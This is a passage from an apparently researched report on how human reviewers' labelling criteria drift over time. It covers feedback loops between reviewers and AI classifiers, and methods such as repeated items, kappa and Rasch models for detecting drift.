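Kulesza and colleagues built a labelling tool that allowed for people changing their minds. Users could sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labelling pictures of cats could put lions in one group and cat posters in another, then move a whole group if they changed their mind about it. People who used the tool revised more labels than people with ordinary labelling software, and their labels were more consistent. Making the doubtful cases visible apparently helped them apply each decision to all the items it affected.

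The tool suits people who get to define the concept they are labelling. A researcher who wants a filter for travel pages may decide what counts as travel, but a moderator is supposed to apply someone else's policy. The same groups could still help a moderator, because a supervisor could use them to see, for example, that "dark jokes" had moved from "no" to "yes".

Later work turned from one person's concept to instructions written for many people. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argued that writing complete guidelines is often impractical even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening out bad workers does not help when the guidelines are ambiguous. Other teams revise their guidelines during labelling. *PrionNER* (2026), which describes a collection of labelled medical texts, lists examples of what it calls guideline drift. At first its two annotators did not label "brain"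 as an anatomical location or "death" as a complication, but the final guideline required both. These categories widened because the project changed its rule, and it then applied the final rule throughout.

### Criteria drift among people who grade AI output

Similar changes appear when people grade a language model's writing. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool to help developers check a language model's output automatically. EvalGen suggests criteria, a person marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looks for automatic tests that agree with those marks.

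EvalGen is a tool that helps people write criteria for evaluating language model outputs. Nine professionals tried it on 100 outputs from a system that extracted names from tweets. They changed their criteria as they graded the outputs, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. The researchers describe a circular problem, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading.

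Participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. Five of the nine participants did the first, and five did the second. Two participants, for example, began with a rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun and marked any output that broke it as bad. After seeing how often the model broke the rule, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

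In that example, the target category, "bad output", narrowed as people found that mild failures were common. Levari and colleagues found that the category "blue" also narrowed when blue dots became more common. But the participants in the EvalGen study could explain what they were changing and why, so their behaviour was closer to revising a policy partway through than to boundary drift.

One participant did the opposite, twice giving a bad mark to an output that seemed acceptable to stay consistent with earlier marks. Reviewers' marks can therefore stay consistent even after they change their minds. If a company scores its reviewers on consistency, some may keep applying a boundary they no longer agree with.

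Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, which continue to refine the law as new cases come in. The study was too short to test this claim, since some participants stopped after ten grades and none graded continuously for much more than ten minutes. It also had no comparison group, and participants did not systematically regrade the same outputs. The study is good evidence that criteria change early in a new task, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who have applied one policy for two years.

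Later research has mostly treated criteria drift as a problem in writing good criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites EvalGen as its closest precedent and describes explicit criteria as the main remedy for unreliable AI judges. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports drift among people who graded a chatbot's answers over three rounds. They still interpreted the criteria differently after the researchers simplified the task, and they tended to reward long answers with many references. Because the task changed between rounds, their marks could have shifted even if their standards had not.

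### Twenty-five annotators, a month apart

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment with repeated items, which the EvalGen study lacked. The researchers asked 25 people to label AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. The annotators chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described in their own words the influencer's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences.

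Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Together they labelled 150 dialogues twice, with five people labelling each one.

The written descriptions grew broader more often than narrower:

| Description | Broader the second time | Narrower | No change in breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 44.2% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
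| Reactions | 46.7% | 20.9% | 32.3% |
| Intentions | 39.7% | 27.9% | 30.3% |

A broader description covers more aspects of a dialogue, but it does not mean that the person now counts milder behaviour as manipulation. The technique labels are more relevant to that question, and their total hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816.

The total stayed flat, but many of the labels changed. On average, people kept only 65% of their earlier labels for a given technique. They were most consistent on techniques with obvious signs, such as "door-in-the-face", where someone makes a large request so that a smaller one will seem reasonable. They kept 75% of those labels but only 41% of the labels for "liking", which is much vaguer. Use of "liking" fell by 25% and use of "labeling" rose by 46%, partly because people replaced "liking" with "labeling".

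The experts also added about 70 technique labels in the second round, while the non-experts dropped slightly more than that. The non-experts had at first found 0.62 more techniques per dialogue than the experts, but by the end they found only 0.22 more. A company that monitored only the team's total would have missed both changes because they nearly cancelled out.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes mainly as growing skill. People worked faster and felt more certain, and agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, where 1 is perfect. Language models also learned more from the later labels. When a model was given 30 labelled dialogues as examples, its overlap with human labels rose from 0.521 for the first round to 0.536 for the second.

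The model test is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The researchers scored the models against labels that the same annotators had given in the two middle weeks. If the annotators' ideas changed early and then settled, their final labels would match the middle ones better than their first labels did, even if the final labels were no more correct. The annotators also had a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first round, so both the middle and final labels came after it. When the researchers required only two of the five annotators to agree on a label, instead of three, the models' advantage was no longer significant.

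Markiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no answer key, so the study cannot separate skill from drift. The results fit a re-sorting among neighbouring techniques better than a general widening. Some of the re-sorting probably reflected skill, since annotators replaced vague labels with more specific ones. But in interviews they also described finding hidden intent in remarks they had first considered neutral, and reading irony as manipulation. A moderator who began to confirm dark jokes as threats might also describe the change as a deeper understanding of the material.

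The experiment did not test the effect of rarity either. An AI had generated the dialogues to depict influence, and the design did not reduce the share of clear examples as the work went on.

Other recent studies with repeated items are much smaller. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Each unknowingly judged 80 items twice. One annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, while the other changed two to it and none away. The latter also labelled 5.6% of items from 2026 papers "annoying" in one batch and 10% in a batch on another day. A real shift of that size would add only three or four "annoying" labels to 80 repeated items, so the repeats cannot confirm it or rule it out.

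*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares one reader's annotations of the same myths, made months apart. The reader divided each myth at much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The sequence of labels was also much the same, but each label started a step earlier or later. When people disagree with their own earlier labels, the changes are therefore not always random noise, though one reader of myths is not enough to predict how moderators' labels would shift.

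### Records from deployed systems

Meta publishes figures the most regularly and usually gives a cause when one changes. OpenAI has documented a change in its rule for reporting dangerous users to the police.

| Record | Cause the company gave | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024: adult nudity fell on Facebook and Instagram, and graphic content rose on Instagram | Adjusted detection software | The items that users saw |
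| Second quarter of 2025: adult nudity appeared to rise on Instagram | Better measurement | The measurement |
| Third quarter of 2025: nudity and graphic content rose on both platforms, and bullying rose on Facebook | Largely reviewer training and new workflows | The reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025: adult nudity appeared to rise on Instagram | Reviewer training and new workflows | The reviewers |
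| Second quarter of 2026: adult nudity fell on Facebook | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement | The items that users saw |
| Second quarter of 2026: graphic content rose on both platforms | Events in the world | The items that users saw |
| February 2026: OpenAI would now report an account it had only banned in 2025 | More flexible criteria | The policy, and perhaps the reviewers |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) gives the 2024 explanation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* states that there was "no actual increase in views" of the nudity the following spring, so the apparent rise came entirely from how the company measured it.

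Changes in measurement or reviewing therefore affected Instagram's nudity figures for three quarters in a row. If reviewers had also drifted during those months, no one could have detected it from the published figures, because its effect would have been mixed with those of the announced changes. There was another break in the series in the next reports, because Meta planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence.

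Meta's accuracy figures also depend on someone's judgment of which removals were correct. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. If the people checking removals adopted a wider boundary for what counts as a violation, measured accuracy would rise even if the company removed the same posts. For example, if 100 of 1,000 removals are mistakes and the checkers come to regard 30 of those 100 as real violations, measured accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

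OpenAI's record concerns one case, the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police. According to O'Leary's letter, reviewers can now refer a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help to assess difficult cases, so both the criteria and the people making the judgment have changed.

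The letter in effect contains two judgments of the same account, one from June 2025 and one from February 2026. The second came after the attack, and nobody who knew the outcome could have considered the account as the first reviewers did. The second judgment shows that the policy changed, but not where OpenAI's reviewers would have drawn the line under the old policy.

For clinical alerts, however, hospitals may lack reliable labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal tests for whether the relation between patients' data and their outcomes has changed since a system went into use. It notes that true labels are slow and expensive to obtain after deployment, and cheaper substitutes can become less reliable over time.

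One of its tests checks whether patients with a given label still look the same as before. They should look the same if only the number of sick patients has risen. If clinicians had started to apply a diagnosis to milder cases, patients with that label would look healthier on average, and the test would detect concept drift. It would not show whether the disease or the clinicians had changed.

None of these sources tracks how the same reviewers label the same items over months or years of working with a classifier. A search of research papers on repeated annotation, Meta's integrity reports and OpenAI's referral rule found no such record. The search did not cover fraud review, clinical alerts or misuse monitoring at other AI companies, where records may exist. At Meta, the opportunity to create one is shrinking as AI takes over content review. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review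 staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI already did half of the company's content review in June 2026 and would do more by the end of the year.

The closest substitute for the missing record comes from work on medieval Latin. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes how one scholar corrected the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. Medieval legal documents repeat many phrases, so the scholar came across 64 sequences of words again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The two sets of decisions agreed 99.3% of the time on parts of speech and 100% of the time on which word depended on which.

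So a person can correct a machine for months without drifting noticeably. But the paper presents these figures as an upper limit, because repeated phrases are the easiest to judge consistently. The scholar could also settle most questions with Latin grammar, whereas a policy on threats doesn't settle how to label many borderline messages.

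## When reviewers and classifiers learn from each other

Reviewers' verdicts train the classifier, and its verdicts may in turn influence the reviewers, so a small shift in judgment could grow with each round of retraining. No experiment seems to have followed people and a classifier through several rounds, but a few have covered a single round or part of one.

### From people to a network and back

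The most complete of these studies is Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They first showed 50 people 100 arrays of 12 faces each, for half a second per array, and asked whether the faces were on average "more sad" or "more happy". Half of the arrays were sadder than the midpoint of the scale, but people answered "more sad" for 53.08% of them. This small bias was mostly due to inexperience, since the figure fell from 56.72% in the first block to 51.87% after that.

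The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network on the 5,000 answers. On 300 new arrays, half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time. The bias had grown from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

In the last step, 50 new people judged 150 arrays on their own and called 49.9% of them "more sad". They then judged 300 more. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. The share of "more sad" among their first answers also rose, from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's, so they could not have been copying it, and their own boundary between happy and sad had moved.

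A chain of only people did not have this effect. Another 50 people studied 100 arrays together with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays. They called 54.8% of them "more sad", which was not significantly different from the first group. When 50 more people saw this second group's answers, their own rate of "more sad" answers hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.45%.

The people at the end of the human chain had much less bias to learn from, so the comparison alone doesn't show that people trust an AI more than each other. Two more groups of 50 help to separate the effect of the stronger bias from that of the AI label. In the group that saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% to 55.28%. In the group that saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI, it rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the stronger bias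 and the AI label therefore contributed. A reviewer may similarly give more weight to a doubtful flag from a classifier than to the same suggestion from a colleague.

### Why the network enlarged the bias

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. They tested this by training the network on other sets of labels with the same small surplus of "more sad".

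| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| The 50 people's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A network that must give a single answer outputs the more likely one. If the pictures don't help predict the labels and 53% of the labels are "more sad", the network is right most often if it always answers "more sad", as it did when the labels were random. If the labels are accurate, the faces determine the answer in nearly every case, so the small surplus of "more sad" labels makes little difference.

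In signal detection terms, the published accuracy and bias figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of −0.08 for the people, and a d′ of about 0.91 and a c of −0.44 for the network. The network was better than the people it learned from at telling sad arrays from happy ones, but it was also much more biased toward answering "sad". Accuracy rose from 63% to 66%, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the larger bias.

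Classifiers can also reduce a bias. The networks in the DiagnosUs experiment did so slightly, but they learned from pooled labels, which are less noisy than individual ones. A platform that trains on one verdict per message will probably see more amplification, especially for borderline messages, where verdicts are least consistent.

An accurate AI can also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots were moving right, and paired them with three simple programs. After people worked with a program that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With a program that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up where 50 people worked only with the biased program, their bias reached about 5 points.

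In Glickman and Sharot's study, people said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. Asking reviewers whether the classifier has affected their judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal much. The researchers did not test how long the effects last.

### Errors that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested what happens when the AI is switched off. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and the rest learned the reverse. The "AI" was a set of labels that the researchers had written in advance. In the first two experiments, 50 of the 60 labels were right, and the ten wrong ones were all on samples with 40% dark cells.

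These errors amount to a shifted boundary. For people who had learned that mostly dark samples were positive, the correct boundary was 50% dark cells, but the AI behaved as though it were somewhere between 30% and 40%. The table shows how often people misjudged the 40% samples.

| Experiment | People | With the AI | Without it, afterwards | People who had not yet used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
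| 1 | 169 | 22% | Not tested | 7% |
| 2 | 199 | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 3 | 197 | 37% | 33% | 7% |

People kept making the errors after the AI was removed. The errors fell by about half in the second experiment but barely fell in the third, and it is not clear why. Practising alone beforehand did not protect people. In the third experiment, one group worked unaided first and had an error rate of 7%, which rose to 37% when they worked with the AI. About 81% of the people in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

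People also applied the AI's bias to samples it had never labelled. When working without the AI, they saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule did not cover. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the AI put an average of 3.72 of the five in the category it favoured, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet worked with it. The second experiment found a smaller difference in the same direction.

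Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new criterion from the AI, or stopped looking closely and needed time to regain control of the task. A new criterion better explains the results for ambiguous samples, because careless guessing should not favour the AI's category. The samples were easy to judge and the written rule was clear, so policy categories, which have vaguer boundaries, may offer even less protection. Because the unaided phase began within the same session, the experiments do not show whether a reviewer would still make the AI's errors the next day.

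Some evidence of lasting effects comes from hospitals. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, reports that endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies found abnormalities less often once they no longer had it. The change occurred in professionals at work, but it may reflect a loss of practice or attention. It does not show that the doctors had adopted the AI's criteria for abnormality.

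### How much warnings help

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with the same task, which tested whether warnings protect people. In the first, each of 175 students was told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI erred, the groups' error rates were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. After the AI was switched off, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%. The only significant difference was between the students told about the errors and those told nothing, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The differences in the unaided phase could be due to chance.

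A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes had a clearer effect. Among 198 people, those who read it had an error rate of about 17% with the AI and 14% afterwards, compared with about 30% and 28% for those who didn't. The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that never had the AI's help. Warned participants still made more errors than that group, so the warning removed only part of the AI's influence.

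There was no evidence in either of the first two experiments that a warning changed how people classified the ambiguous samples. This is discouraging for flag review, where most disputed items are ambiguous. Whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives also made no significant difference, which suggests that reviewers could adopt a boundary that is too narrow as well as one that is too wide.

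Knowing how often an AI is wrong may not be enough for reviewers to catch its errors. The students who heard nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22.3% of the time, which was closer to the true 16.7% than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed its errors the most. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people who matched faces with an AI's help did about equally well whether they read that it was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. None of these warnings named the kind of item the AI got wrong. A message such as "this classifier often flags dark jokes" might work better, because reviewers would know where to look harder.

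### Radiologists who see the classifier's verdict

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, measured how seeing an AI's verdict affects specialists. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had developed cancer within two years. They read the set once without AI and again at least six weeks later with the AI's scores and markings on the images. The AI ran at a threshold that an earlier study had set to match the average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

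The last column of the table converts the published counts into the criterion c.

| Reading | Women with cancer flagged | Healthy women flagged | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 64% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 84% | 33% | −0.28 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 78% | 15% | 0.13 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 0.63 |

Seeing the AI's verdicts moved the radiologists about 45% of the way from their own criterion to the AI's. They changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. About two thirds of the changes to negative were right, but the other 57 were wrong because the women had cancer. The radiologists always used the AI in the second session, so some of the change could have come from seeing the same cases again.

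The AI partly undid a shift that the unusual test set had probably caused. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. However, the original readers were different people, who could also see the women's medical histories. A classifier with a fixed threshold can therefore hold reviewers' boundary steady when prevalence changes. A classifier that engineers keep retraining on the same reviewers' verdicts would drift along with them and lose that advantage.

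An AI that flags more cases than reviewers do seems to lead them to flag more too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI cleared 71.5% of healthy women, while radiologists who read first cleared 84.5%. Second readers who followed the AI would have recalled an estimated 208 women per 1,000, compared with 168 when they followed a radiologist. They also detected a smaller share of the cancers, 85.2% against 90.7%, so something besides their boundary had changed.

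An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study of 60 mammograms in which radiologists working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they could see its output. Only 14 of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study as a pilot.

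Specialists don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's predictions as independent of what they already knew. In a feedback loop, that mistake could matter more than the underweighting. If a classifier has learned from a team's verdicts, its agreement with the team partly reflects those verdicts, and a reviewer who treats that agreement as an independent second opinion will become too confident.

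The radiologists in these studies saw the AI clear some images and flag others. A review queue contains only items the classifier has flagged. Unless the platform also shows reviewers a score, any weight they give to the flags can only push them towards confirming.

In a registered experiment described in Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, 12 people judge whether arrays of coloured shapes are "bad", with and without a simulated AI, when 10%, 33%, 67% or 90% of the arrays are bad. The AI intervenes only when its answer differs from the person's first answer. In earlier experiments in the series, this kind of assistance improved performance when half of the cases were bad but made it worse when only 10% were.

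The experiment is complete. The team posted results on 20 January 2026, according to a copy of the trial registry entry for Syfrah (2022) last updated that month, but no journal article about them seems to have appeared. Whatever the results, the design leaves the question of drift open because each person worked for about an hour and received feedback after every answer, and the simulated AI did not learn from anyone.

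### Labels only for flagged items

In a real flagging system, the classifier also determines which items reviewers judge. Machine-learning researchers call the result selective labels, because only the selected items are labeled. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 8,000 of the platform's 10,000 threats, and nobody reviewed the other 2,000. If engineers count unflagged messages as harmless when they retrain the classifier, it will learn from those 2,000 threats to treat similar messages as harmless.

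Suppose messages have a severity from 0 to 100, the classifier flags everything above 50, and reviewers confirm everything above 60. If the reviewers' boundary drifts down to 52, they will confirm more of the queue, but a message at 48 is unaffected because it never reaches them. The drift can affect such messages only when engineers use the new verdicts to retrain the classifier or reset its threshold. They might well lower the threshold, because reviewers now confirm nearly everything they see and the classifier's precision looks excellent. Messages at 48 will then enter the queue.

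Narrowing is harder to reverse than widening. If reviewers drift up to 70 instead, the retrained classifier learns to stop flagging messages in the 60s. Even if the reviewers later return to their old boundary, they cannot confirm threats they no longer see. When a category widens, reviewers still see the newly included messages and can reject them.

Breast screening can use an outside source, the cancer registry, to find cancers the classifier missed. The registry used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed that the AI alone had failed to flag 118 of the 379 cancers. Platforms have no equivalent record of threats. User reports recover only the missed messages that someone noticed and chose to report.

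Selection also distorts measures of the reviewers themselves. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, first readers cleared 97.7% of healthy women, while the arbitrators who made the final decision cleared only 52.5% of those they saw. The arbitrators received only mammograms that another reader had already flagged, so their lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they were worse. Error rates from a review queue are likewise a poor guide to how the same people would judge ordinary messages.

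### A simple model of repeated rounds

A short formula shows how drift might build up over several rounds of retraining. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real system. Let d be the distance between the applied boundary and its original position, in points on the severity scale. In each round, some steady influence, such as rare targets or fear of missing a case, pushes the boundary by s points. A share λ (lambda) of the existing displacement also carries over from the previous round:

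d(t+1) = λd(t) + s

If λ is below 1, the displacement levels off at s / (1 − λ). With a push s of 2 points per round, it levels off at 4 points when λ is 0.5 and at 20 points when λ is 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, the displacement keeps growing.

| λ | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Never |
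| 1.1 | 12.2 | 31.9 | More than 100 | Never |

The early rounds are a poor guide to the later ones. After one round the displacement is 2 points in every row, and after two rounds it is between 3 and 4.2. A company that checked its reviewers twice and found a shift of 3 or 4 points could be near the end of the drift or near the beginning.

λ also determines how long drift lasts after its cause is gone. If the push stops, half of the displacement disappears in one round when λ is 0.5, but this takes between six and seven rounds when λ is 0.9. Adding labels from a source that does not drift would lower λ. If these labels made up a fifth of the training data and the classifier averaged the two sources, a λ of 1.1 would fall to 0.88, and the displacement would settle at about 17 points instead of growing without limit.

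For reviewers who start each round fresh, λ is roughly the factor by which the classifier enlarges the displacement in its labels, multiplied by the share of the classifier's displacement that reviewers then adopt. In the experiment with faces, the network enlarged the bias about fivefold, and by the last block people had adopted about three quarters of the network's bias, which gives a λ of about 3.7, far above 1. But the network did not enlarge the bias at all when its labels were nearly accurate, and people who judged moving dots adopted only 10–20% of the program's bias. Together, these two results give a λ of 0.1 to 0.2.

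The figure of 3.7 is very uncertain, since the bias in the original answers could plausibly have been from 1 to 6 points. It also could not hold for long, because a bias of 15 points cannot grow fivefold when the maximum, reached by a network that calls every array sad, is 50. In a real loop with a λ above 1, growth would eventually have to slow, though perhaps only after the classifier had begun to flag a large share of harmless messages.

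Experienced reviewers carry over part of their own earlier shift, which adds to λ. In the Deusto experiments of 2023, people kept about 45% of their additional errors in one case and 87% in the other after the AI was removed, though only minutes had passed. The queue may also add to λ. A classifier trained on wider labels sends more mild messages, so severe ones make up a smaller share of what reviewers see. According to range-frequency theory, that would widen their category further even if they ignored the classifier's verdicts.

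These experiments gave values of λ both above and below 1, so they do not show whether drift in a working system would level off or keep growing. No company or researcher appears to have published a value of λ for a deployed flagging system. Estimating one would require measuring the reviewers' boundary before and after several rounds of retraining.

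## How drift among reviewers could be detected

Detecting drift requires comparing how reviewers judge the same items at different times. Many organisations instead measure how often their reviewers agree with one another, which is easier but doesn't detect a shift that the reviewers share. Such a shift can even raise the agreement rate.

### Why agreement checks miss a shared shift

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 messages. Each says yes to 200, and they disagree on 40, half in each direction. They therefore agree on 96% of messages. Two people who said yes to a random 20% would agree on 68%, because both would say yes to 4% of messages and no to 64%. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

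κ = (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.875

A year later, both reviewers have started to count dark jokes as threats. Each now says yes to 300 messages, and they still disagree on 40. Chance agreement has fallen to 58%, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.905

The reviewers now confirm 50% more messages, and their agreement score has risen although they still agree 96% of the time. The score corrects for chance agreement, which is lowest when yes and no are equally common, so the same rate of agreement gives a higher score as the yes rate approaches 50%.

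Psychologists who used trained observers to record children's behaviour encountered this problem in the 1970s and called it observer drift. *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* reports a laboratory experiment in which observers worked in pairs. Pairs told only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more with each other but less with the reference codings. Pairs also told how well they matched the reference codings improved on both measures, and pairs given no feedback got worse on both. A company that rewards its reviewers only for agreeing with each other may be encouraging them to drift together.

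Two groups can also have the same level of internal agreement while applying different boundaries. In a master's thesis, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman had 16 students record disruptive behaviour from videotapes of a nursery school. One trainer taught half of them, and the others worked out their own interpretation of the same written code. Average agreement was 66.1% in both groups, but the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour. Students also agreed more with their own partner (70%) than with members of other pairs (62%). The groups differed from each other rather than changing over time, but a manager who looked only at agreement within each group would have missed the difference.

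### What people do when they know about a check

Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, found that observers worked to a different standard when they knew someone was checking. They trained 18 students to code family interactions on videotape. Agreement with the reference codings fell by an average of 16% as soon as training ended. Some students knew in advance which two later sessions the researchers would check, and they did better in those sessions than in the ones before and after.

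Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, describe a more extreme case. Two observers believed they were watching different children and that nobody could check their work, but they were sometimes watching the same child. Their agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day. Two other pairs, who expected occasional announced checks, reached 76% and 72% agreement on check days and between 57% and 66% on most other days. On one day without a check, all four observers in these pairs happened to attend a lecture that described a study of observer drift. Their agreement rose almost to the training standard that afternoon and fell again the next day.

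These studies were tiny, used complicated codes, and probably measured mostly carelessness. Taplin and Reid note that performance dropped abruptly and then stayed level, a pattern that a gradually moving boundary would not produce. But people also seem able to switch boundaries to suit an audience. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), observers who knew which of two assessors would check them shifted their criteria towards that assessor's. When they did not know about the check, they recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor.

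A monthly audit that reviewers expect would therefore measure how they judge during audits. Telling reviewers that hidden checks exist, without saying which items they are, should affect their judgments less. Taplin and Reid told one group that the researchers would later check a random fifth of their work, and its accuracy fell about as much as that of people who expected no checks.

### Re-marking old examination scripts

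Examination boards routinely compare scoring over time, because a given score should mean the same from one year to the next. NAEP, the US government's programme of national school tests, gives current markers a pool of answers that were scored in a previous assessment. It also sends some answers to a second marker in the same year, 5% in its large state samples and 25% in its smaller national samples.

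The government's education statistics agency, NCES, sets a tolerance for the second comparison. According to its *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*, agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement among the earlier markers, or within 10 percent for questions with four or more score levels.

A platform that adopted that tolerance would miss a fairly large drift. If the two reviewers who agreed on 96% of messages moved together from saying yes to 20% of messages to saying yes to 25%, and made individual slips as often as before, their old and new verdicts would agree on about 91% of messages. That is above the 88% limit, even though the reviewers would be confirming a quarter more messages. Counting how many verdicts changed in each direction would be more informative than measuring agreement, because drift changes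 verdicts mostly in one direction, while slips change them in both.

The choice of which old answers to rescore also matters. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes sets with equal numbers of answers from each old score, sets in proportion to the old scores, and mixtures of the two. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) points out that the usual statistics assume a different sampling method from the one testing programmes use. A lopsided set can make random disagreement look like drift, as the skin biopsies from Boston show.

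### Estimating how strict each marker is

Boards also use statistical models to estimate each marker's strictness. The most common is the many-facet Rasch model, which in a version that allows for drift is

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_j − β_i − β_rt − d_k

P_k is the probability that marker r gives student j a score of k on question i at time t. θ_j is the quality of the student's work, β_i is the difficulty of the question, and d_k is the difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to k. β_rt is the marker's strictness at time t, and it falls as the marker becomes more lenient.

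With yes/no verdicts under one policy, the model reduces to

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ_j − β_rt

Here θ_j is the severity of a message and β_rt is the reviewer's applied boundary, the severity at which the reviewer has a 50% chance of saying yes. If a reviewer goes from confirming 30% of messages of a given severity to confirming 40%, the boundary has dropped by 0.44 on this scale.

A reviewer may judge only a few test items each month, which makes monthly estimates of their strictness noisy. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many‑facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reduces this noise by assuming that a rater's strictness this month is probably close to last month's. The model also estimates how much each rater's strictness tends to change, so a supervisor could see which raters are steady.

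No version of the model can detect a shift by the whole team unless some items are repeated from month to month. If every θ and every β in a given month rises by the same amount, the predictions do not change. If all the reviewers became more lenient while all the messages became correspondingly more severe, the verdicts would look the same as if neither had changed. Repeated items remove the ambiguity because their severity is fixed.

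In examinations, drift can have little effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales with ranges of 432–582 points. The company sells marking, so it has an interest in the result. A student's score also combines many questions, which dilutes any drift, while the decision about a flag may depend on a single verdict.

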